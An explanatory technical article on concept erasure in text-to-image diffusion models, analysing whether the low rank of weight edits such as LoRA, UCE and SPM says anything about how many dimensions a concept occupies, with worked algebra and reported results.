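# Low-rank weight edits and the dimensionality of concepts in diffusion models

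## Concepts, weight edits and the meaning of rank

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures from written descriptions. Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of such models, was trained on images and captions from the web, so it can imitate living painters, draw the faces of real people and produce nudity. Retraining a model without the unwanted images takes a great deal of computing time. Many researchers instead add a matrix of corrections to some of the finished model's weights, so that a prompt for a painting in the style of Van Gogh produces one in another style. Researchers call this concept erasure. A "concept" here is anything a prompt can call up in an image, whether an object, a person, a style, an attribute or a kind of content such as violence. Similar edits can adjust a concept without removing it, for instance by making the people in a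 picture older or younger.

Many of these corrections are small in the sense that the added matrix has low rank. Low rank could imply that the concept is also low-dimensional inside the model, perhaps a single direction in a vector space, depending on what rank measures and what it means for a concept to have a dimension.

### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion consists of an image autoencoder, a denoising network and a text encoder (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). The design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can turn a latent back into pixels. Generation happens entirely on latents because they take much less computation to process than full images.

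During training, the procedure takes the latent of a real image, mixes in random noise and asks the denoising network to predict the noise that went in. Written out, training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the true noise, z_t is the noisy latent at noise level t, c is the encoded caption and ε_θ is the network's prediction. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, removes a part of the predicted noise, and repeats this for some tens of steps until a clean latent remains for the decoder. A random seed fixes the starting noise. Different seeds give different pictures for one prompt, while the same seed and prompt (with the sampler's other settings fixed) give the same picture again, which is what lets researchers compare an image before and after an edit.

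At each step the network in fact makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅))

with a guidance scale s above 1; 7.5 is a common setting. This matters for erasure because the sampler amplifies whatever trace of a concept survives in the prompted prediction.

The prompt reaches the network as text embeddings. A text encoder, usually the one from CLIP (a model trained to match images with their captions), splits the prompt into tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and outputs one vector for each. The encoder also mixes information between tokens, so in "a photo of a puppy" the vectors of the neighbouring tokens carry some information about the puppy. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a method for erasing many concepts at once, treats this information as a separate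 problem, since an edit aimed only at the word "puppy" can miss it.

The embeddings then influence the image through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each such layer holds three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and computes

Q = W_Q φ(z_t),  K = W_K c,  V = W_V c,  output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where φ(z_t) stands for the network's current representation of the noisy latent and d is the length of a query or key vector. Every position in the latent supplies a query (a row of Q), and every token supplies a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the average of the values under those weights. Keys therefore govern where in the picture a word acts, and values govern what it contributes there. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a review of image generators, describes the result as a soft alignment between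 parts of the prompt and regions of the image.

Edits usually target the key and value projections, W_K and W_V. Each is a linear map that takes text embeddings directly as input and multiplies them by a matrix. A small change to the matrix changes a word's effect in every image. Some methods, such as Unified Concept Editing, compute the new projections from a formula (a closed-form edit), while others find them by training.

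### Rank and low-rank adaptation

Call the original weight matrix W₀ and the added matrix ΔW, so that the edited layer uses W₀ + ΔW. The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions it acts on. Take a matrix with the rows (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (3, 6, 0). It has nine entries, but every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 0), so its rank is 1. Multiply it by any input (x₁, x₂, x₃) and the result is

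(x₁ + 2x₂) · (2, 1, 3).

The matrix computes one number, the amount of the input that lies along (1, 2, 0), and multiplies a fixed output, (2, 1, 3), by that number. It sends inputs such as (2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 5) to zero because they have no component along (1, 2, 0). Changing the middle row to (1, 2, 1) raises the rank to 2, because the rows are no longer all multiples of one row. The matrix then computes two numbers from the input and can produce combinations of two fixed outputs.

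A rank-1 edit to a key or value projection shifts each token's key or value in proportion to the component of the token's embedding along one direction. The edit therefore changes the key or value of every token whose embedding isn't orthogonal to that direction, even if the token is unrelated to the target. This is one way an edit aimed at one painter can damage the model's output for another.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the standard way to train an edit of this kind. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it to adapt large language models cheaply. They freeze W₀ and write the change as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product cannot have a rank above r, however long the training runs. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the edit begins as no change at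 all. The layer then computes

h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

where α is a constant that sets the strength. After training, one can add the product into W₀, and the edited model runs as fast as the old one. Strength and rank are separate matters: multiplying a matrix by any number other than zero leaves its rank as it was. So a user can turn a LoRA up or down, or reverse it with a negative α, without giving it any new directions to act on.

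LoRA saves many parameters. In SDXL, a later and bigger Stable Diffusion model, a key projection maps a text embedding of 2,048 numbers to a key vector of 1,280. A LoRA of rank r for this projection needs r × (2,048 + 1,280) parameters.

| Edit to one 1,280 × 2,048 matrix | Trainable parameters | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, r = 1 | 3,328 | 0.13% |
| LoRA, r = 4 | 13,312 | 0.51% |
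| Unrestricted (rank up to 1,280) | 2,621,440 | 100% |

The rank r that a paper reports is a cap, and a trained edit may make nearly all of its change in fewer directions. The rank also describes only a single matrix. Stable Diffusion v1.4, the version that many erasure papers edit, has 16 cross-attention layers and hence 32 key and value projections. A "rank-1" edit to all of them contains 32 reading directions and 32 writing directions, which need not agree from layer to layer. When Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, describe their erasing module as having only one intrinsic dimension, they mean that the module in each layer consists of one vector that reads and one that writes. This describes the edit and does not by itself show that a concept such as Snoopy or Van Gogh is one-dimensional.

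### Three things "the dimension of a concept" can mean

Edit rank is the smallest rank at which a weight edit removes or controls a concept. Its value depends on which layers the edit may change, what the concept should turn into, how complete the removal must be and how much harm to other concepts is tolerable. Relaxing any of these requirements may lower the edit rank.

A different count is the number of independent directions in the space of text embeddings that evoke the concept. Researchers talk of directions because the direction of a token's vector carries most of its meaning and its length much less, as *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) argues. One direction might be nearly enough for a cartoon character with a distinctive name. But *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that "violence"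 covers bloodshed, gunfights and riots, and argues that no single direction can represent such a broad concept. One way to get a number is to embed many prompts about the concept and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The result depends partly on the chosen cut-off. *Training-free Editioning of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) sets the size of a concept's subspace with a cut-off of 95% of the variance, and a cut-off of 99% would give a subspace at least as large.

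Another quantity is image variety, the number of ways in which pictures of the concept differ from one another. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk et al., 2026) uses the prompt "An image of an elf", which can produce a Christmas helper or a majestic immortal depending only on the random seed. The paper treats a prompt as selecting a distribution of images. Varying the embedding of the word "elf" while holding the rest of the prompt fixed produces a set of distributions that the paper calls the concept manifold, a curved surface in the space of possible distributions. Its dimension at a given point is the number of independent small changes to the embedding that alter the model's output. This is narrower than raw visual variety because it excludes differences between elves that no change to the embedding could produce.

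The elf example shows how much these numbers can differ. Suppose an edit maps the embedding of "elf" to the key and value that "person" would have received. Changing a matrix's output for one vector takes only a rank-1 correction, whatever the vector represents. The edit removes both the Christmas helper and the immortal, because both meanings enter the prompt through the same word. The edit rank is 1, while the image variety might be in the dozens.

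The opposite mismatch can also occur. Pictures of one politician's face may vary little, yet a user can ask for him by his full name, a nickname, the office he held or a description. An edit that acts only on the direction of his name may leave some of the other prompts working. If the embeddings that evoke a concept span k dimensions and a layer's edit has rank r, with r smaller than k, then that edit leaves at least k − r of those dimensions unchanged. The concept may not survive, since an unchanged direction may not correspond to any prompt a person could write, and another layer's edit may act on it. Even so, removal under the concept's own name is weak evidence about the concept's full extent, and synonyms and paraphrases are a much better test.

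Some of the confusion comes from the word "concept". *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a variable with a range of possible values, such as sex or artistic style. "Van Gogh" is then one value of the variable "style". The paper proves that a variable with L possible values occupies at most L − 1 dimensions, so sex, with two values, needs at most one. If a variable breaks down into independent parts with L₁, L₂, … values, the bound is the sum of the (Lᵢ − 1). For example, if style consisted of three independent parts with four values each, there would be 64 possible styles, but the bound would be 9 dimensions rather than 63.

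These bounds hold in the space of the gradients that steer denoising (the score), and Wang and colleagues warn that they may fail for other representations. The bounds also assume that a concept affects its own separable part of the picture. Sex across species violates this assumption, since male deer have antlers and men do not. The distinction between a variable and its value is still useful even where the bounds fail. Erasing Van Gogh, for example, means moving one value of style onto another, and the difference between two points is a single direction, however many dimensions style may have.

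The inference under test is that if a low-rank edit is enough to remove or control a concept, then the concept itself is low-dimensional in the model. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for adjusting attributes such as age, comes close to this inference when it states that low-rank training "identifies the minimal concept subspace". The inference also assumes that an edit must act on every direction the concept occupies in order to succeed, which the elf example gives some reason to doubt.

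The assumption doesn't come from LoRA. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight change needed to adapt a model to a task has a low "intrinsic rank", but they did not expect a small r to work for every task. Their counterexample is a task in a language other than the one the model was trained on, where retraining the whole model could certainly do better. A low-rank change may be enough when the model already contains most of what the task requires. The rank of that change describes the difference between the original and adapted models, but doesn't show how the model stores any one concept.

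### How researchers score an edit

An edit must meet several requirements at once, and the usual terms for them come from Lu and colleagues. Efficacy means that the edit removes the concept when a prompt uses its name, and generality means that it also does so when a prompt uses a synonym. Specificity means that images of unrelated concepts stay close to those of the original model. Lu and colleagues add that a prompt for an erased concept should still produce a natural-looking image, either of something generic or of the broader category the concept belongs to.

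Testers usually measure the erasure of objects and famous faces by classifier accuracy. They generate, say, 200 images from "a photo of the airplane" and run a separate image classifier on them. After a successful erasure, the classifier should rarely label the images "airplane", whether the prompt used that word or a synonym, and it should still recognise birds and cats. In their survey, Kim and Qi call the share of images in which the classifier still finds the concept the Erasure Success Rate, although a lower value means a better erasure. For nudity, testers often count the exposed body parts that a detector finds across a fixed set of prompts. The weakness of both measures is that a garbled image passes as easily as a sensible replacement.

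Lu and colleagues combine the three accuracies into a harmonic mean,

H = 3 / [1/(1 − Acc_e) + 1/Acc_s + 1/(1 − Acc_g)]

where Acc_e is the accuracy on the erased concept, Acc_s on the others and Acc_g on the synonyms. A harmonic mean punishes a single bad score. Imagine a model that nobody has edited, with an accuracy of 98% on all three. Its specificity is excellent and it has erased nothing. An ordinary average of the three terms would still award it 34%, whereas H comes to about 3%.

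The CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *CLIPScore* for judging image captions. They found that the raw cosine usually lies between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiply it by 2.5 to spread the values out. Erasure papers tend to multiply by 100 instead, so scores near 30 are normal there. A low score is good on prompts for an erased style but bad on ordinary captions. Work on sliders reports ΔCLIP, the change in score from the original image to the edited one, measured against a text that describes the intended edit. Stable Diffusion usually takes its text encoder from CLIP as well, so the score and the model may share some weaknesses.

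LPIPS compares two images without using the prompt. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) designed it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* to match human judgements of similarity. Pixel-by-pixel differences match these judgements poorly, since blurring a picture changes its look a lot but its pixel values little. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to detect generated images, describes the calculation. Both images go through a network trained to classify photographs. LPIPS takes the internal activations at several layers, weights their channels, computes the difference at each layer, averages it over the image and adds up the layers. Identical images score 0. With the seed held fixed, a low LPIPS between the pictures before and after an edit means that the edit barely changed them. This is the desired result for a concept that the edit should preserve,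 but a sign of failure for a concept that it should remove.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two whole collections of images. Its source is *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). The method passes both collections through Inception, another image classifier, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each, and computes the distance between the two from their means m₁ and m₂ and covariances C₁ and C₂:

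FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. Erasure papers typically generate images from captions in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with descriptions; Lu and colleagues use 30,000 of them. FID is good at catching general decay, such as a model that has begun to produce mush. It is a poor detector of narrow losses. If an edit aimed at Van Gogh also wipes out Monet, 30,000 pictures of kitchens, dogs and buses will hardly register it, and only a test that asks for Monet by name will.

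## What the algebra of closed-form edits implies about rank

One can work out the rank of a closed-form edit by hand before generating any images, so these edits are a good first test of whether low rank reveals anything about a concept. The two formulas below are from TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing) and Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which generalises TIME.

### TIME and Unified Concept Editing

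Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built TIME to change a model's default associations, such as the red of roses. The user supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". For every token of the source prompt, TIME finds the same token in the destination prompt, takes its embedding c* there, and computes the key or value that the unedited layer would give it, v* = W_old c*. It discards the extra token "blue", whose influence survives in the encoder's new embedding of "roses". TIME then chooses the matrix W that minimises

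Σᵢ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

where the cᵢ are the embeddings of the source tokens. The second term adds up the squared changes to all entries of the matrix, and λ sets how much they count. Since the whole expression is quadratic in W, setting its derivative to zero gives a single minimum:

W = (λW_old + Σᵢ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

TIME solves this separately for each key and value projection, which takes about 0.4 seconds in all on a consumer graphics card.

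Orgad and colleagues tested 104 such edits on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using CLIP to classify each image as closer to the source or the destination prompt. For the source prompt itself, 88% of the edited models' images matched the destination, up from 10.5% without an edit. For related prompts, such as "a puppy" after an edit that turns dogs green, the figure rose from 12% to 69%. But the edits also affected neighbouring prompts that should have stayed as they were, such as "a cat". The share of correct images for these prompts fell from 90% to 68%.

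A single λ resists change in all directions equally, so TIME has no way to protect cats in particular. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the general penalty with a list. UCE takes a set E of embeddings to edit and a set P of embeddings to preserve, and minimises

Σ_{c∈E} ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ_{c∈P} ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

The solution is

W = (Σ_{c∈E} v*cᵀ + Σ_{c∈P} W_old ccᵀ) M⁻¹, with M = Σ_{c∈E} ccᵀ + Σ_{c∈P} ccᵀ

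M must be invertible, but a short list of embeddings cannot guarantee this because text embeddings in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 768 dimensions. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add the coordinate axes of the embedding space to the preserved set. If the axes are the only preserved vectors and each has weight λ, UCE reduces to TIME.

Only the target v* changes with the purpose of the edit. To erase an artist, UCE sets v* to the output for a destination concept such as "art". To moderate "nudity", it uses the output for an empty prompt. To debias a profession, it sets v* = W_old(c + α₁a₁ + … + α_p a_p), which adds weighted attributes to the original embedding c, and adjusts the α's until the generated people show the desired mix.

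### Where the low rank comes from

Subtract W_old from the UCE solution. Since W_old = W_old M M⁻¹, the preserved terms inside the bracket cancel, and what remains is

ΔW = [Σ_{c∈E} (v* − W_old c) cᵀ] M⁻¹

Every term of the sum is a column vector times a row vector and so has rank 1. A sum of m such terms has rank at most m, and multiplying by M⁻¹ cannot raise it. The rank of the edit is therefore at most the number of edited embeddings. The size of the preserved set does not affect this bound, because the set enters only through M⁻¹, where it changes the input directions that the edit acts on.

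With one edited embedding, ΔW = αβᵀ, where α = v* − W_old c and β = M⁻¹c. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, use the same factorisation for a related closed-form method and note that an update for one target and one token has rank at most one. This is true for "golf ball", "Van Gogh" and "violence", and would be equally true for a string of random letters that evokes no concept. The rank also stays at 1 when a debiasing step mixes five racial categories into "doctor", because the step adds them into one vector v*.

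The low rank of these edits follows from the formula, and the bound on it is the number of embeddings the editor lists. For a concept of several tokens, UCE aligns only the last token with the last token of the destination, which makes one embedding per concept. TIME edits every token, and it also edits three variants of the prompt, beginning "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of". "A pack of roses" and its variants contain 25 words in total, so the bound for TIME is at least 25. (The actual rank may be lower, since a token whose embedding is the same in the source and destination prompts contributes nothing.) The difference between the two bounds doesn't reflect the complexity of the concept, which is the same in both methods. Gandikota and colleagues erase up to 1,000 artists in one edit, and at that number the bound exceeds the size of the matrix, so it no longer constrains the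 rank.

The rank bound is also a poor guide to what an edit achieves. In a trial on eight validation edits, Orgad and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 100,000. Generality fell from 67.8% to 33.1% and specificity rose from 65.4% to 74.5%, although the number of edited embeddings, and therefore the bound, stayed the same. Including the three prompt variants raises the bound. At λ = 0.1, including them raised generality from 60.2% to 67.8% and lowered specificity by 2.4 points, but at λ = 0.01 it barely raised generality and lowered specificity by 5.7 points.

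UCE's single-concept results vary in the same way. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, using the embedding of each object's name and specifying no concepts to preserve. On average, the classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, and its accuracy on the other nine did not drop. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 0% for French horns, from 85.4% to 14.8% for garbage trucks, and from 73.8% to 8.4% for churches. After UCE moderated "nudity", a nudity detector flagged only 49% fewer images across 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate content. This may be partly because many prompts can evoke nudity without the word. The choice of layers probably matters too, since a method that trained the rest of the network and left cross-attention unchanged achieved a 64% reduction.

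### A worked example in two dimensions

A toy case shows what one reading direction can and can't do. Let the embedding space have two dimensions and let W_old be the identity matrix, so that the unedited layer returns every embedding unchanged. The concept to erase is c = (1, 0), its destination is (0, 1), and the only preserved embedding is p = (0.6, 0.8). Then

M = ccᵀ + ppᵀ, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64)

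and its inverse has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). This gives α = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and β = M⁻¹c = (1, −0.75), so

ΔW = (−1, 1)ᵀ(1, −0.75)

For any embedding x, the edit computes the single number x₁ − 0.75x₂ and adds that multiple of (−1, 1) to the output. For c the number is 1, so the output moves all the way to (0, 1). For p it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the output does not change. For a synonym of the erased concept at (0.9, 0.436) it is 0.573, so the output moves about 57% as far as it does for c. For an unrelated neighbour at (0.8, 0.6), which the editor did not protect, the output still moves 35% as far.

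The table compares this edit with two variants. One drops p from the preserved set and relies on an extremely small λ. The other keeps p and also preserves the coordinate axes with a weight of 0.1.

| Embedding | p not preserved | p preserved | p preserved, axes at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept (1, 0) | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Synonym (0.9, 0.436) | 90% | 57% | 54% |
| Neighbour (0.8, 0.6) | 80% | 35% | 36% |
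| Preserved p (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 0% | 7% |
| Destination (0, 1) | 0% | −75% | −56% |

All three edits have rank 1 and differ only in β, which determines their practical effects. Protecting p tilts β away from p, which helps the neighbour but leaves much of the synonym intact. The formula does not distinguish a synonym from a neighbour, because both are embeddings that nobody listed.

Real edits spill over in the same way. When Orgad and colleagues edited a model so that prompts for a software developer produced more women, prompts for a CEO produced more women too. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such effects fall largely on a small group of concepts related in meaning to the erased one.

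In the last row of the table, preserving p unexpectedly gives the destination a negative reading, and its output moves from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25), most of the way towards the concept that the edit was meant to erase. The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because β must be at right angles to p and only one line is. With 768 dimensions, many more directions meet that condition. Still, Wu and colleagues identify the response of the shared destination as one of two ways in which successive edits build up interference, and they add the destination to the embeddings that each update must preserve. Methods with null-space constraints go further by restricting β to directions that the preserved set does not occupy.

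Suppose the editor also lists the synonym and stops preserving p. Both words can then move fully to (0, 1), and the edit has rank 2. But the output for p loses its first coordinate and becomes about (0, 0.78). The rank rose because the editor listed another word. It doesn't show whether the extra direction belongs to the concept or to its neighbours, which depends on the embeddings.

### Many layers and a nonlinear network

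The analysis so far concerns one matrix. In a closed-form edit of one embedding, the reading direction β = M⁻¹c depends only on text embeddings, which are the same for every cross-attention layer. If the lists and weights are also the same for every layer, all 32 key and value projections share one reading direction, unlike the layers of a trained adapter. The whole edit then uses only one number per token from the text. Each projection multiplies that number by a different output direction, and the network processes the results in ways that matrix rank does not describe.

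Consider a token whose reading is s. In a key projection, its key shifts by sα. Before normalisation, the token's attention weight at an image position with query q is exp(q·k/√d), so the shift multiplies it by

exp(s q·α/√d)

The factor depends on q, so it differs at every position in the image, and because the attention weights must sum to 1, the other tokens' weights change too. The altered output then affects the queries in later layers and, through the partly denoised image, in all later steps. A different seed gives different queries throughout. The same rank-1 edit can therefore turn different elves into different people, and the pixel changes need not lie along one direction or even a few.

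The contributions of many layers also add up when the network is purely linear. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, study a chain of matrices in which each layer receives the previous layer's output. For two layers with edits Δ₁ and Δ₂, the total change is

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁) + W₂Δ₁

The sum of two rank-1 edits can have rank 2. In general, rank-R edits in L layers can produce a total change of rank RL. Zeng and Lee prove that, if certain matrices are invertible, then for any desired change some choice of edits gives the best rank-RL approximation.

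The result extends to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, by choosing biases large enough to keep the units in their linear range. Under a mild assumption, low-rank edits can make a fully connected network reproduce any smaller one if their rank is at least the larger network's width times the ratio of the smaller network's depth to the larger one's. For example, a network of 20 layers and width 1,000 would need rank 100 to reproduce a network of 2 layers. Such edits exist, but training may not find them. Diffusion models are also built differently, because their key and value projections all take the text directly and do not form a chain. Still, the theorem shows that low rank in each layer does not guarantee a simple change in the model.

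An edit at the projections can also have too little effect on the image. In *Empty Space*, Novello and Tonello (2026) used UCE to erase Van Gogh from SDXL. The CLIP score on Van Gogh prompts fell only from 33.81 to 33.56, and classification accuracy from 100% to 86%. Closed-form methods work well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Novello and Tonello attribute the difference to the size of the key and value projections, which have 19 million parameters in that model and 340 million in SDXL. They got better results with a method that penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets most of them to zero, which lowered the CLIP score to 30.00 and the accuracy to 72%. However, accuracy on Picasso fell further, from 100% to 58%.

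Novello and Tonello say their method concentrates the concept in a "lower-dimensional subspace", by which they mean fewer non-zero parameters. This differs from low rank. The identity matrix is almost all zeros but has full rank, while a matrix of ones has no zeros but has rank 1. Nothing in their method keeps the rank of ΔW low. So the edit that removed more of Van Gogh on SDXL did not have UCE's rank bound, but the comparison changes too many other things to show that rank made the difference.

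### How many dimensions a linear eraser removes

A separate line of algebra does derive a number of dimensions from a concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) work with labeled vectors, such as a language model's internal activations for words tagged by part of speech. They ask what one must remove from the vectors so that no linear classifier can recover the label. A linear classifier is any predictor that multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant.

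Belrose and colleagues prove that linear classifiers do no better than a constant guess, under every convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so if the means are equal, its average output is the same for every class. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average output, so the predictor can do no better than always giving that output. Conversely, they show that if a constant guess is the best linear predictor under the usual cross-entropy loss, the class means must be equal.

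LEACE, the eraser that follows from this, is

r(x) = x − S⁺PS(x − μ)

where μ is the overall mean and S rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled vectors correlate with the labels, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all maps of the form "matrix times x plus a constant" that satisfy the condition, this one changes the vectors least on average. With k classes it removes at most k − 1 dimensions, since the differences between k mean vectors span no more than that. The bound in *Concept Algebra* has the same form.

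To erase 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from the activations of the language model BERT. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it relies on. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common class. The size of that edit would overstate the dimension of "part of speech" by a factor of about 21.

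The 17 is better founded, but it depends on the labels. Merging the 18 classes into "noun" and "everything else" reduces it to 1, and "Van Gogh or not" also gives at most 1. LEACE can be built into a key or value projection, since W_old r(x) equals (W_old − W_old S⁺PS)x plus a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, this gives a rank-1 edit backed by a theorem, which seems to be what is needed to infer low dimension from low rank.

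The theorem does not extend to the generated image, because it covers only class means and linear classifiers. Suppose half of all prompts that evoke Van Gogh lie at +5 along some axis, half lie at −5, and all other prompts lie at 0. The class means are equal, so LEACE removes nothing, but a classifier that uses the absolute value along that axis can identify every Van Gogh prompt.

Real embeddings behave similarly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) applied LEACE to four image encoders' embeddings of celebrity photographs, removing one direction for each binary attribute. It scored classifiers by the chance that a random image with the attribute ranks above a random image without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new images, while a small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.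 Removing one direction eliminated nearly everything a linear classifier could use, but most of the information about the attribute remained.

A denoising network is a far larger nonlinear model than the one He and colleagues trained, and its many layers could reconstruct what an edit removed. In language models, Belrose and colleagues had to fit erasers one layer at a time, passing the cleaned activations on to the next layer, because erasers fitted independently to the original model may fail to remove the concept when applied together. In a diffusion model, this sequential fitting would run through every layer at every denoising step.

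Belrose and colleagues' experiments with this layer-by-layer procedure also show that edits of the same rank can do very different amounts of damage. Erasing part of speech from LLaMA 7B, a language model, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces of the same rank left the error at 0.69. A similar eraser that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, which they attribute to damage to other useful features. They conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from a general nonlinear reader without destroying much else, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

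## Erasing a concept with a one-dimensional adapter

The low rank of a closed-form edit follows from its formula. A trained edit is a more informative test, because training could fail to remove a concept when it has only one direction per layer to work with. Even one success would show that a rank-1 edit can remove the concept, at least for the prompts tried. Much of the early evidence comes from two methods presented in 2024, SPM, an erasing module by Lyu and colleagues, and MACE, by Lu and colleagues. Both groups ran their main experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022.

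### How SPM works

SPM (short for "semi-permeable membrane") freezes the original weights and adds one term to a layer's output:

y = Wx + (v_regᵀx) · v_sig

This is a rank-1 LoRA in different notation, with v_reg as the reading vector and v_sig as the writing vector. Lyu and colleagues insert such a pair into the linear and convolutional layers throughout the denoising network, so most of the pairs take image features as input, not text embeddings. Together, the pairs add about 0.05% to the model's parameter count.

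Training needs no collection of images. It uses the original model's noise predictions for the target concept, ε(c_tar), and for a destination concept, ε(c_dest), which is an empty prompt by default. For the target concept, the edited model should predict

ε(c_dest) − η · (ε(c_tar) − ε(c_dest))

and the erasing loss is the squared distance from this value. With η = 0, the target would simply inherit the destination's prediction. Lyu and colleagues use η = 1, which overshoots the destination and moves the prediction as far again from the target.

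A second loss, latent anchoring, penalises changes to other concepts. It samples embeddings c with a probability proportional to

(1 − |cos(c, c_tar)|)^α

and penalises any difference between the edited and original predictions for them. Embeddings that point almost the same way as the target hardly ever come up, so synonyms remain free to change, while distant concepts get most of the protection.

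The last component, which Lyu and colleagues call Facilitated Transport, acts only when the model generates an image. It multiplies the adapter's term by a strength γ, computed from the prompt. γ is the larger of two numbers: the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept's name in CLIP's text space, and the share of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt. For a long description of a night sky that ends "in the style of Van Gogh", the cosine is only 0.46, but the whole name occurs in the prompt, so the adapter runs at full strength. The edit is much weaker for a prompt about a bus.

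### What SPM removed

To test the erasure of Snoopy, Lyu and colleagues put his name into 80 prompt templates and generated ten images from each. The CLIP score (the cosine similarity multiplied by 250) fell from 74.43 to 55.48. They measured damage to other concepts by the FID between images generated before and after the edit. It was 28.39 for Mickey, 30.75 for Spongebob, 18.61 for Pikachu, 10.11 for dogs and 7.40 for legislators. On COCO captions, the FID against real photographs stayed at 13.24.

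It is harder to tell how thoroughly Snoopy disappeared. Lyu and colleagues also used CLIP to classify each image as closer to "Snoopy" or to the empty destination prompt. CLIP matched only 20% of the images to the empty prompt, up from 0.6% before the edit. This is weak evidence that the edit failed, because almost any cartoon dog probably fits "Snoopy" better than it fits an empty prompt. The claim that the removal is sufficient rests mostly on sample pictures, in which Snoopy is gone.

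The method also worked on artistic styles and on single paintings that the model had memorised. For styles, Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling γ, which leaves the rank at 1. Erasure lowered the CLIP score from 74.01 to 51.80 for Van Gogh and from 71.57 to 32.69 for Rembrandt. For paintings, they compared images from before and after erasure using a copy-detection score, on which higher means more alike. After they erased *The Starry Night*, its score was 0.09, compared with 0.84 for Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and 0.87 for his *Café Terrace at Night*.

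Rank-1 adapters erased both a single Van Gogh painting and his whole style. The rank of a successful edit therefore doesn't measure the size of a concept, since the style covers hundreds of his paintings and many that he never made.

Erasing nudity took more training and different settings, but the adapter still had rank one. Lyu and colleagues trained it for five times as many steps, raised η to 3, weakened the anchoring tenfold and doubled γ, with the word "nudity" as the only target. Across the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of inappropriate content, a detector found 85.3% fewer exposed body parts than in the original model's images. When they moved the adapter to a version of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists had fine-tuned, it left some figures unclothed until they doubled γ there too.

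### Adapters with more dimensions

Lyu and colleagues made one direct test of whether a single dimension is enough. They erased Mickey with adapters of dimension 1, 2, 4 and 8, where the dimension is the maximum rank in each layer.

| Dimension | CLIP score for Mickey (71.94 unedited) | Mickey images that CLIP assigned to the empty prompt | FID, Snoopy | FID, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.04 | 13.50% | 31.28 | 7.40 |
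| 2 | 61.96 | 15.25% | 32.08 | 8.43 |
| 4 | 62.70 | 14.88% | 31.21 | 7.53 |
| 8 | 62.01 | 16.62% | 32.04 | 7.96 |

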